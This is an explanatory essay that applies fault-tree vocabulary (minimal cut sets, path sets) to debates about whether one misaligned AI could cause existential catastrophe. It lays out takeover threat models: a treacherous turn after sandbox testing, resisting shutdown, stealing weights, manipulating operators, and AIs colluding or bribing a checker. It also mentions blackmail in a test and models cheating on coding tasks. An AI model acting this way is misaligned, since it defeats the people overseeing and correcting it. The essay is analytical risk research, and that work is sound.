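# Whether a single event is enough for AI catastrophe, or several failures are needed

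## Cut sets, their order and what a single point of failure is

AI risk researchers disagree about how much would have to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. Some think one event could be enough. The usual candidate is a misaligned system (an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept) gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. Others think that the developers' training and testing, containment, the law, and whatever resistance people and rival AI systems could put up would all have to fail. Still others expect no decisive event and worry about damage that accumulates. If one event is enough, safety depends on ruling out that event, but if a route to catastrophe requires all four failures, preventing any one of them closes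 it.

Safety engineers have long asked whether a single failure is enough to cause disaster in missiles and reactors, and they have exact terms for the problem. *Fault Tree Analysis*, by Ruijters and Stoelinga, traces the method of that name to a study of a ballistic missile at Bell Labs in the 1960s. The nuclear industry then adopted it, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published what became the standard textbook in 1981. Writers on AI have since borrowed the method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) includes fault trees among the methods for analysing catastrophic AI risk. The minimal cut set, the central concept for this question, is defined in the glossary of *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

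### A valve and two pumps

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a disaster back to its possible causes. The analyst starts with the disaster, called the top event, and asks what would immediately cause it. The analyst then asks the same about each cause, stopping at the basic events, which are not broken down further. Gates connect each event to its causes. An AND gate passes failure upward only if all its inputs fail, while an OR gate does so if any input fails.

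*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) uses a small water system as an example. Water flows from a source through one valve and then through two pumps side by side, either of which can supply the reactor alone. The top event is "no flow of water to the reactor". The three basic events are that the valve fails closed (V), pump 1 fails to run (P1) and pump 2 fails to run (P2). P1 and P2 sit under an AND gate, because the pumps stop the flow only if both fail. That gate and V sit under an OR gate.

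A cut set is any set of basic events that, if they all occur, cause the top event. The valve and pump 1 together form a cut set, but a wasteful one, since the valve would have stopped the water by itself. A minimal cut set is a cut set from which no event can drop out. The water system has two:

- {V}
- {P1, P2}

The order of a minimal cut set is the number of events in it, so {V} has order one and {P1, P2} has order two. People outside the field call a first-order cut set a single point of failure, and the valve is an example.

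For larger trees the analyst finds the minimal cut sets by algebra, writing a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND. Suppose someone had drawn the water system more clumsily, with an AND gate at the top and two conditions beneath it: that at least one of the three parts fails, and that either the valve or both pumps fail. The top event T is then

T = (V + P1 + P2) · (V + P1 · P2)

Multiplying out gives terms such as V · P1 and V · P1 · P2. These are redundant, because V is already a term on its own and needs no help. Striking them leaves

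T = V + P1 · P2

which is the same pair of minimal cut sets as before. Vesely and colleagues stress that this always happens: two trees that are logically equivalent have the same minimal cut sets, however different they look on paper. An argument about order therefore cannot turn on how somebody arranged the gates. It can turn on which events they chose to put at the bottom, since splitting one event into two, or merging two into one, changes the count.

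The requirement that a cut set be minimal matters for AI because scenarios of catastrophe are often long stories in which a company cuts corners, a test misses something, a regulator is slow and a system escapes. A story with six failures does not show that catastrophe takes six, since some of them may contribute nothing to the result, like pump 1 in the set {V, P1}. To show that the order is six, one has to show that preventing any one of the failures would have prevented the catastrophe.

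### Order and probability

Analysts usually list minimal cut sets by order, shortest first, because shorter sets tend to contribute more to the probability of failure. For example, a system might have two minimal cut sets, one with a single event of probability 0.01 and the other with three events of probability 0.1 each. Each of the three is ten times as likely as the single event, but if they are independent, the probability that all three occur is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The system's probability of failure is then about 0.011, and roughly nine tenths of it comes from the single event.

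Adding the two figures double-counts the cases in which both cut sets occur, but here the error is only 0.00001. According to the US Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), the double counting is very small when failure probabilities are below about one in a thousand. It matters more when the events are more likely, and an analyst then has to correct for it.

The effect can be far stronger in real machinery. Vesely and colleagues analyse a pressure tank that a pump fills in sixty seconds. A pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer should stop it if the switch sticks. The tank has five minimal cut sets. Three are pairs, each made up of a failure of the pressure switch and a failure of one other part, and each has a probability of about one in a hundred million or less. The other two are single events: a defect in the tank itself, at 5 in a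 million, and a relay whose contacts stick, at 30 in a million. The relay accounts for 86% of the risk, the tank for 14%, and the three pairs together for less than 0.1%. The timer is a good backup for the switch, but both stop the pump through that one relay.

The authors had set this exercise to many students, and they report that the most common mistake is to jump straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch, which looks like the part that matters, and miss the relay completely. The relay was by far the largest risk in the system, and it was easy to overlook even in a diagram with six components. Someone who draws a tree for AI and finds only long cut sets in it may have missed a short one in the same way.

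The rule of thumb that low-order cut sets dominate assumes that all basic events are improbable to roughly the same degree, which may not hold for AI. In the example above, the three-event set is more likely than the single event once each of its members has a probability above about 0.22. At 0.5 each, the set has a probability of 0.125, more than twelve times that of the single event. The number of sets also matters, since ten separate three-event sets with a probability of 0.001 each are together about as likely as one event at 0.01. *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (San Martín Silva and López Droguett, 2024) treats both the number of minimal cut sets and their sizes as signs of how reliable a system is.

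The foreword to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) warns against attending only to rare single mishaps with terrible consequences. Disasters also result from combinations of events that are each likely and nearly harmless alone. According to the foreword, these are often the greater danger, "contrary to common perception". Someone who thinks AI catastrophe takes five failures, each more likely than not, therefore has no reason to be reassured by the number of failures alone.

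The figure of 0.001 came from multiplying the three probabilities, which is valid only if the events are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the others more likely. If a common cause made all three happen together whenever any of them did, the chance of the set would be 0.1, ten times that of the single event. Vesely and colleagues describe independence as the best case and say that the true figures for sets of two or more events may be much higher than the calculated ones. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, proposed a definition of "single failure" that includes any set of occurrences that cannot be shown to be independent of one another, so three parts that fail from one cause would count as a single failure.

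### Path sets, or the same question from the side of survival

Besides cut sets, which describe ways to fail, every fault tree has path sets, which describe ways to stay safe. If none of the events in a path set happens, the top event cannot happen. A path set is minimal if removing any event from it would break that guarantee. The minimal path sets of the water system are {V, P1} and {V, P2}, because water reaches the reactor if the valve stays open and either pump 1 or pump 2 runs.

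The two descriptions are duals. An analyst converts one into the other by swapping the AND and OR gates and replacing each failure with its absence. In discussions of AI, some people describe how catastrophe would happen and others describe what survival depends on, and it is easy to miss that they are making claims about the same tree.

A safeguard is anything that could stop a route to catastrophe. If survival requires three safeguards, A, B and C, to all work, the failure of any one of them is a first-order cut set, so there are three single points of failure. If survival requires only one of the three to work, the only cut set is the failure of all three, which has order three. The table adds a middle case and shows the probability of catastrophe under each arrangement if every safeguard has an independent 0.1 chance of failing. Each letter in the cut sets stands for the failure of that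 safeguard.

| What survival needs | Minimal cut sets | Minimal path sets | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B and C | {A}, {B}, {C} | {A, B, C} | 0.271 |
| Any two of the three | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | 0.028 |
| A or B or C | {A, B, C} | {A}, {B}, {C} | 0.001 |

The safeguards are equally good in every row, but the risk differs by a factor of 271 between the first and the last. A list of safeguards therefore can't show how safe we are unless we also know which combinations of failures would cause a catastrophe. For example, "We have alignment research, evaluations and regulation" could describe the first row or the third.

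Because of the duality, every cut set shares at least one event with every path set. If a cut set and a path set had no event in common, all the events in the cut set could occur while none of those in the path set did, and the top event would then both happen and not happen. If a cut set contains only one event, that event must therefore be in every path set, as the valve is in the water system. Such an event is a single point of failure, and there is no way to survive without preventing it.

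Conversely, anyone who denies that there are single points of failure has to show that some way of surviving would remain after any single event. An optimist who accepts that a misaligned system might appear must therefore be able to identify safeguards that would still work once it exists, while a pessimist who considers its appearance sufficient for catastrophe is claiming that no safeguards would.

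### What the analyst takes for granted

No event is enough to cause an outcome by itself. For example, closing a valve stops the water only if there is no second pipe. Engineers therefore separate failures from standing conditions, which an analyst assumes are already true and so does not count as failures.

The analyst's choice of which conditions to include as events can change the order of a cut set without any change in the system. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a computer with one data bus, the channel its parts use to communicate. A bus failure counts as a system failure only while the computer is in use, because staff can repair the bus during scheduled downtime. If the tree includes "the computer is in use" as an event, the cut set is {in use, bus fails} and has order two. If the analyst assumes the computer is in use, the cut set is {bus fails} and has order one.

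A fault tree in *BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022) makes the same point with an event that is a failure. The tree describes how the coronavirus could come to be present on a building site. In one branch, an infected worker joins the team and the checks miss the infection. In the other, the team uses an infected object and disinfection fails. Both minimal cut sets have order two, so the system has no single point of failure. The paper introduces a logical language that lets an analyst find the cut sets on the assumption that some event has already happened. If the infected worker has already arrived, a detection error is enough to bring about the virus's presence on the site, so that error is now a single point of failure.

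People arguing about AI can misuse the choice of what to count as a failure and what to treat as background. Anyone who wants to deny that a single event could be enough can always add more conditions to the list, such as the misaligned system's need for electricity, data centres and somebody to build it. By that method, no disaster in history had a single cause. An analyst can also treat the failure of half the safeguards as background and then claim that one more failure would be enough for catastrophe. That claim may be true, but it applies to a world in which those safeguards have already failed.

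Fault-tree notation suggests a reasonable test for which events to take as given. It has a separate symbol, shaped like a house, for an event that is normally expected to occur and is not itself a fault. Electricity passes that test easily. The existence of very capable AI probably passes too, at least for people who expect companies to go on building more capable systems whatever happens. A broken safeguard does not pass, and anyone who takes one as given should say so. People disagree about whether the decision to build a system that nobody knows how to align is the normal course of business or the first failure in the chain, so they will count failures differently even if they agree about every fact.

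### The choice of top event

The analyst also has to decide which disaster the tree is about. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that the top event for a crewed rocket might be loss of the vehicle, the crew or the mission, and that each choice is likely to give a different tree. They add that analysts get the definition of the top event wrong surprisingly often.

For AI, the top event is existential catastrophe: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, or permanent loss of human control over the future. A weaker top event would change the answer. If the top event for the water system is "less flow than two pumps supply" instead of "no flow", the loss of either pump is enough. The minimal cut sets become {V}, {P1} and {P2}, all of order one, even though the system is the same. Whatever causes a worse outcome also causes any milder outcome contained in it, so weakening the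 top event can shorten the shortest cut set but never lengthen it. It would be much easier to find a single AI failure that could kill a thousand people than one that could end civilization, and evidence about the smaller disaster does not settle whether a single failure could cause the larger one.

The definition of existential catastrophe is an OR gate with three inputs. A single event that permanently ended human control of the future would be a first-order cut set even if everyone survived. Extinction alone is a stricter top event and may require more events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints and analyses extinction separately. Two people who seem to disagree about cut-set order may have different endpoints in mind, one thinking of lost control and the other of extinction.

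### Three claims that sound alike

Arguments about AI risk often run together three claims that this vocabulary keeps apart:

1. There is at least one first-order cut set.
2. There are many first-order cut sets.
3. Catastrophe is probable.

The second claim implies the first, but there are no other implications among the three. A system could have one single point of failure with a probability of one in a million and nothing else wrong with it, which would make the first claim true and the other two false. A system can also have many single points of failure and still rarely fail. Vesely and colleagues invite the reader to draw up a long list of single events that would immobilize the family car. Most people could fill a page with such events, although cars usually start in the morning.

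Catastrophe can also be probable without any single point of failure. If it required three independent failures, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability of all three would be about 0.73. Catastrophe can also be probable when there are many single points of failure, even if each is unlikely. If there were fifty independent ones, each with a probability of 0.03, the probability of at least one occurring would be about 0.78.

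Aviation regulators treat order and probability as separate requirements. Under the rule for aircraft wiring in the Code of Federal Regulations' *System safety* section, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. A manufacturer with a single point of failure cannot satisfy the rule by showing that the part almost never breaks. Showing that disaster takes two failures is not enough either if both are common. For AI, showing that a takeover by one system is very unlikely does not refute the claim that a single event is enough for catastrophe, and someone who shows that catastrophe takes several failures still has to say how likely those failures are to occur together.

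## The case that one misaligned system is enough

The best-known candidate for a single failure that could cause catastrophe by itself is a misaligned AI system that becomes too capable for anyone to stop. Nick Bostrom made the case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He made the case more bluntly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for the general public. All three works are about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at almost every mental task.

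### From an unintended goal to a takeover

The argument begins with training, which adjusts billions of numbers until an AI system's outputs score well. Engineers cannot tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who sought out energy-rich food, but it produced humans who like sweetness and who later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. Likewise, training a system to win people's approval could produce one that pursues something else that went along with approval during training, such as people expressing happiness. With more power over its surroundings, the system might find that the best way to get people to express happiness is to drug them.

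A goal in this sense does not require feelings. The chess program Stockfish steers toward a win whatever its opponent does. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) predicts that superintelligent systems will pursue real-world outcomes just as persistently, because long and difficult tasks require it. Shutting a system down or giving it a different goal would usually prevent it from reaching its original one, so a capable system would have reason to resist both. It would also have reason to gather resources, which help with almost any goal. Because of this tendency, known as instrumental convergence, the argument does not require the system to be hostile.

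Bostrom argues that testing may not reveal a bad goal before it does much harm, because a weak system with bad goals does best by cooperating and a strong one no longer has to. He describes this change in behavior, which he calls the treacherous turn, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book. In his example, driverless trucks and military drones cause accidents for years, but the accidents become rarer as engineers make the systems smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so they let it out, and it takes over. They had relied on a pattern that held only while systems were weak.

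Deliberate patience is only one way this could happen. A system might accept its own shutdown if it calculated that its programmers would give the replacement a similar goal, and it might even malfunction in a way that left them overconfident about the next design. The turn can also come without any earlier deception. Bostrom's example is a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes smart enough to realize that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests would not have revealed the danger, even though the system behaved honestly in all of them.

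The turn is catastrophic only if the system wins. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence could, because it was first, get a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. (This requires more than causing human extinction, since the system must also survive.) MIRI's researchers point out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that in three days the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a system about as clever as a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us, because it could copy itself almost instantly and work around the clock.

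In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes one way a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, which he regards as a lower bound on what it could do. The system emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order and persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture assembles itself into microscopic machines, which spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. The argument does not depend on this particular method. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can predict that a superintelligence would defeat us without predicting how, just as anyone can predict that the chess engine Stockfish will beat them without predicting its moves.

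The usual safeguards would then stop working. Containment relies on human operators, and Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could manipulate them in ways they would not understand even while watching, much as someone from the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and not see why the air comes out cold. Laws work only if someone can detect and punish violations, and deterrence works only if someone survives to retaliate. Even rival AI systems might not help, since Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. If people set one AI to check another's designs for hidden weapons, the designer could offer the checker half the universe for approving them.

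### Why the later steps add no further failures

Someone who counts safeguards might draw this story as four events under an AND gate: the system is misaligned (M), containment fails (C), law and deterrence fail (L), and rival systems fail to stop it (R). The top event T is then

T = M · C · L · R

and the only minimal cut set has order four. The pessimists' answer is that C, L and R are not basic events, because M causes all of them. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal has a reason to defeat each safeguard and the ability to do it. Replacing C, L and R with their cause gives

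T = M · M · M · M = M

which is a first-order cut set. The FAA's proposed definition of a single failure would also count these four as one.

Pessimists can think catastrophe is fairly likely without holding that every safeguard is certain to fail. Suppose the probability that the system is misaligned (M) is 0.5. If each of the three safeguards had an independent 0.1 chance of failing, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005. If instead each had a 0.95 chance of failing, given that the system is misaligned and the earlier safeguards have failed, the probability would be 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.43. Adding another step that is this likely lowers the estimate only slightly, which is why pessimists are not persuaded when someone points out how many things have to happen.

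MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) quotes Jack Rabuck, who noticed this disagreement while listening to an interview with Yudkowsky. The interviewer thought extinction required a long chain of events, so breaking any link would save us. Yudkowsky thought many things had to go right for us to survive, and Soares has made a similar argument.

How much the substitution proves depends on which event M stands for. If M is "a misaligned system gains a decisive strategic advantage", catastrophe follows almost by definition. Bostrom writes that any attempt to stop such a system will fail, but a system that could be stopped would not have had the advantage. That event already includes the defeat of every safeguard, so its cut set is short only because the analyst has merged several events into one. The claim that a superintelligent system with a bad goal would get the advantage needs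 a separate argument. A safeguard could still prevent that step, and most critics who accept that misalignment is possible disagree with Yudkowsky about it.

### Building superintelligence and building it wrong

People often shift between two first-order claims here. Let S be the event that somebody builds superintelligence, and let M now be the event that the system they build is misaligned. One claim treats S as enough for catastrophe by taking M as given, and the other treats M as enough by taking S as given. A fault tree that includes both events has the cut set {S, M}, which is of order two.

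| Claim | Single event | Standing condition | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building is enough | Somebody builds superintelligence | Developers use methods and knowledge like today's, which produce misaligned systems | A realistic chance that those methods produce an aligned system |
| Misalignment is enough | The superintelligence is misaligned | Somebody builds superintelligence | A safeguard that would probably hold against such a system |

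The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), states its claim without qualification, but the thesis sentence inside the book qualifies it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal site Lawfare, quotes the thesis that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a largely friendly review, is sympathetic to the qualified version but objects to the way Yudkowsky and Soares alternate between the two. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* makes the related complaint that the book's central statement is probably false as worded.

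The condition matters because Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So on his view, {S} is a cut set only for a civilization that knows as little about alignment as ours does.

The second claim is much easier to accept. Someone who thinks developers have a 90% chance of aligning the first superintelligence must reject the first claim, but could still believe that nothing would save us in the other 10% of cases. This person would be fairly optimistic about the outcome while still thinking that a single failure is enough for catastrophe.

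Either claim is plausible only if "misaligned" means something severe. Current models already do things their developers did not intend, such as cheating on coding tasks, and this is plainly not enough for catastrophe. Yudkowsky would count a powerful system as a success if it carried out one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The failure he has in mind is a system that kills every human, and he thinks present methods would produce one almost every time.

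### The first critical try

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again. Yudkowsky's central reason for pessimism is that this stops working once AI reaches some level of capability. He argues that developers can learn from a misaligned system's mistakes below that level, but that a misaligned system above it would kill everyone. Alignment therefore has to work the first time anyone runs a system this capable, which he calls the "first critical try". A system would be capable enough if, for example, it could break out onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacked.

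This argument rules out recovery as a safeguard. It does not show that the first try would fail, since spacecraft and bridges sometimes work the first time. Yudkowsky's case for that also depends on the claim that experience with weak systems is a poor guide to strong ones. Developers cannot train a system on examples of it killing people, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that the result carries over to dangerous ones. Some problems may also appear late. If deliberate deception is typical in when it appears, about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after systems have started to deceive the people testing them.

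Yudkowsky and Soares give a more everyday version of the argument in their book's online supplement, and a commenter reproduced it in the debate under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Suppose you want to know whether your co-worker Bob would make a good dictator, so you make him the mock dictator of your town. Even if he behaves well, you have learned little about what he would do with real power, because he has no army and the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job.

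Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, deny in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that a sharp line separates a "before" from an "after". They point out that a large range lies between a powerless agent and one that could easily take over the world. Microsoft, for instance, is in that range, since nobody could simply switch it off but it could not wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through the range too, with people observing and correcting problems along the way. They say this has already worked at OpenAI, whose models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

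In the debate about *The Problem* on the LessWrong forum, Yudkowsky replies that slowness does not help. He compares this to a city raising a dragon that will one day be able to burn it down. The citizens can gather as much experience as they like with the baby dragon, but whether it takes a day or a decade to grow up, that experience still has to carry over correctly, in one step, to a dragon that could defeat their army.

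The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, to whom Yudkowsky was replying, accepts that the two situations differ but asks why the difference should be fatal. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so showing that alignment would fail in the new conditions requires identifying which features of those conditions would break it. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for explosive self-improvement) notes that several reviewers of the book found the same gap.

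Yudkowsky has tried to fill this gap by counting. In his example, 24 things change between the two regimes. Researchers notice milder forms of twelve earlier, and clever researchers foresee another six. That leaves six surprises, and some of the solutions to the eighteen known problems will also fail on the first try. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and a sceptic, has a good answer, which is that the problems may not be independent. If 24 independent problems each have a 0.95 chance of going well, the chance that all of them go well is only about 0.29. To reach 0.9 overall, each would need a chance of about 0.996, which sounds absurdly high. But the same reasoning would have "proved" that nobody could build an AI that draws pictures people like, since it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right together. Those problems were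 not independent, and one general improvement solved many of them.

In the fault tree, Yudkowsky's two dozen changes are inputs to an OR gate, so any one of them is enough to cause failure. Correlation between them makes it less likely that at least one occurs, even though it would make a set of backup safeguards more likely to all fail together. The sceptic's point therefore supports the optimists' case, although it does not include an estimate of how strongly the problems are correlated.

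The debate under Barak's post is about the narrower question of whether a misaligned system would show itself early. The optimists expect a long sequence of models, each a little more capable than the last and with more responsibility in the real economy. They argue that one of these models could strike without warning only if all its predecessors had hidden their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If catastrophe came, humanity would more likely have had "many shots and missed them all" than a single shot. The other side replies that catching earlier schemers improves the monitoring, but nobody can test the improved monitoring against a system capable of taking over until one exists. Even so, one participant who sided with Yudkowsky conceded that a system with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected more powerful systems to follow, which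 would give a warning.

I find it hard to see how either side could settle this from the armchair.

Both sides accept that if anyone builds a capable enough AI, there will be a first system whose failure nobody could undo. They disagree about how much people can learn from earlier systems, which affects how likely that failure is. One critic in the debate on *The Problem* guessed that three years of working alongside roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely.

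### Evidence about the system's goals

Barnett and his co-authors object more generally that the theory makes no predictions anyone could test before it is too late. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a friendly manner is weak evidence, since companies trained the systems to have one. Barnett and his colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. They argue that many motives are compatible with sharing cookies, but the sinister ones are implausible without specific evidence.

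Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence of "alien drives", including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and flattery are all too human, and also rare. A reader of their essay replied that a human who became superintelligent might be a disaster too, so the goals do not have to be alien to be dangerous. This seems to be the right reply for the question of cut sets.

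Critics also dispute the comparison with evolution. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. Barnett and colleagues therefore think that training is more like a child's upbringing than like evolution, and upbringing predicts people's values fairly well. Kraus adds that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it or devised tests for it. Yudkowsky anticipated this sort of reply in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence by optimizing for something else, and that the intelligence it produced did not keep the original goal. One case is weak evidence, but the critics' comparison with upbringing is also an analogy.

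Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to solve alignment alone would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans could not tell its correct proposals from its wrong ones. Kraus agrees that this is difficult but finds it hard to rule out a system clever enough to be useful and safe enough to use.

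If these objections succeed, they refute only the claim that building superintelligence is enough for catastrophe. One misaligned system could still be enough, because a lower chance of misalignment doesn't show that anyone would survive it.

### Whether anything would stop it

Kraus's second question, whether a misaligned system would succeed, is the real test of that claim. Three chapters of the book follow a fictional AI called Sable, which evades its guardrails, steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), gains access to biology labs and starts a pandemic. Kraus finds several points in the story where somebody could have stopped it. Researchers could have taken it as a warning when Sable began to reason in a language they could not interpret. The company could have secured the weights, and the labs could have secured themselves. Cheap, fast models could have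 read everything Sable wrote and looked for signs of malice.

Each of these would add an event to the cut set if it had a fair chance of holding. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a superintelligence would find another way around. This is hard to dispute for a system far beyond human ability, but less convincing for the moderately superhuman systems that would presumably come first. Kraus, for example, doubts that such a system could quickly invent self-replicating microscopic factories, since science takes experiments as well as thought. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would learn more from existing data, rely on simulation, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

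Kraus also expects billions of capable AI agents to exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and some of them might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side either. Their answer depends on ordinary agents also being hard to align. If they turn out to be easy enough to align, they are a safeguard, and one misaligned superintelligence is no longer enough to cause a catastrophe.

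Kraus's third question is what happens before superintelligence. At the start of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet the world has no meaningful AI regulation and Sable's makers do no real safety testing. Kraus called this implausible in 2025, when Europe already had its AI Act and developers were testing their models for deception. Kraus seems right that the world would prepare, but it is unclear whether the preparations would work. Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from public alarm because they think humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus replies that such a sweeping claim would need its own book.

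### Preventing the event

If the pessimists are right, adding a safeguard that acts after a system becomes misaligned reduces the risk of catastrophe very little. Suppose misalignment has a probability of 0.5 and existing safeguards fail 95% of the time when it occurs, so the risk is 0.475. Adding another safeguard that also fails 95% of the time lowers the risk to about 0.45, while halving the chance of misalignment lowers it to about 0.24.

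Yudkowsky makes the same point about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. We could learn that a medium-strength system is planning to kill us and still not know how to build a strong system that isn't, and a less careful company may build one anyway. Training a system against a detector of bad thoughts also partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. A defender of MIRI's position in the debate on *The Problem* was less dismissive. He or she agreed that control research, which looks for ways to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, is important and more likely to work if progress is gradual, but worried that it might end up "too fast and sloppy" to save us.

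In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that the leading developer would have to align one system well enough to perform a "pivotal" task, one drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a misaligned system. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he said he did not advocate this. He expected that within two years of the first developer becoming capable of destroying the world, five more would be capable of it too, so one careful company could not solve the problem by holding back.

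By 2025, MIRI's leadership put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response and called on governments to halt AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. They think the treaty has to be worldwide because it makes no difference who builds superintelligence first.

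## The case that many separate failures are each enough

Some pessimists argue that the risk is high because many things have to go right. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022) argues that most possible outcomes end in ruin and only a narrow range end in survival. He was answering people who kept telling him that he seemed to expect catastrophe even though only a narrow range of outcomes would lead to it. He puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do) above 90% within our lifetimes.

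### What has to go right

Soares gives about fifteen requirements in three groups, and says that there are others:

- The state of the world. There has to be some way of using early AGI that would prevent the world's destruction, and a leading organization has to know of it and accept it. That organization needs enough time to build AGI, align it and put it to use, and no government can flail around in a way that stops it.
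- Technical alignment. Alignment researchers need a central influence on how developers build AGI. They have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, work on the problems productively, and do much of this before there is an AGI to study.
- The developers. The first teams to have AGI have to care about alignment in the right way. Their managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under immense pressure, and their staff have to notice warning signs. The team can't split up, and it can't leak the technology or the insights behind it.

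Soares leaves out misuse because he is fairly optimistic about it. He thinks that if humanity cleared all these hurdles, the people in charge would probably be reasonable enough to handle the rest. His 90% estimate therefore covers only misalignment.

Because survival needs all of them, the failure of any one requirement is a first-order cut set. Writing F1 to F15 for these failures, the top event is

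T = F1 + F2 + … + F15

It doesn't matter for this purpose that the list is incomplete, since further requirements would add more single points of failure without lengthening these.

Soares does assume that humanity will face the alignment problem under some time pressure. Humanity might avoid this if, for example, researchers learned to copy human brains into computers before anyone built AGI. He grants that the chance of survival is at least as high as the chance of avoiding this situation, but he considers the latter small.

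### Five requirements at 0.7

Suppose humanity survives only if five independent things go right, each with a probability of 0.7. The probability that all five go right is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. The probability of catastrophe is then about 0.83, even though humanity would probably meet any one of the requirements. With fifteen independent requirements, each could have a 0.85 chance of going right and the probability of catastrophe would still be above 0.9.

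If the five factors were perfectly correlated, so that all went right or none did, the chance of survival would be 0.7. Soares expects this objection. He had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, the mistake of splitting an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent. A critic could accuse him of the same mistake in reverse. He agrees that his factors are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, and that the chance of survival is higher than the product of their probabilities.

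The difference can be large. Suppose humanity has a 0.5 chance of turning out to be competent about AI and meeting every requirement, and otherwise has a 0.4 chance of meeting each one. Each requirement still has a 0.7 chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five is now about 0.505, and fifty more requirements would lower it only to about 0.5. Soares likewise concludes that however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

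So his 90% depends much more on that judgment than on the length of the list. His main evidence is the US government's response to COVID, when it banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought and warned citizens not to use any. He infers that an AI accident would not make people act more sensibly either. One pandemic is weak evidence for a number as high as 90%, and Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, draws a different lesson from it. Governments reacted much faster to COVID than to climate change, so Barak thinks they can respond at very different speeds.

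### When one success makes up for another failure

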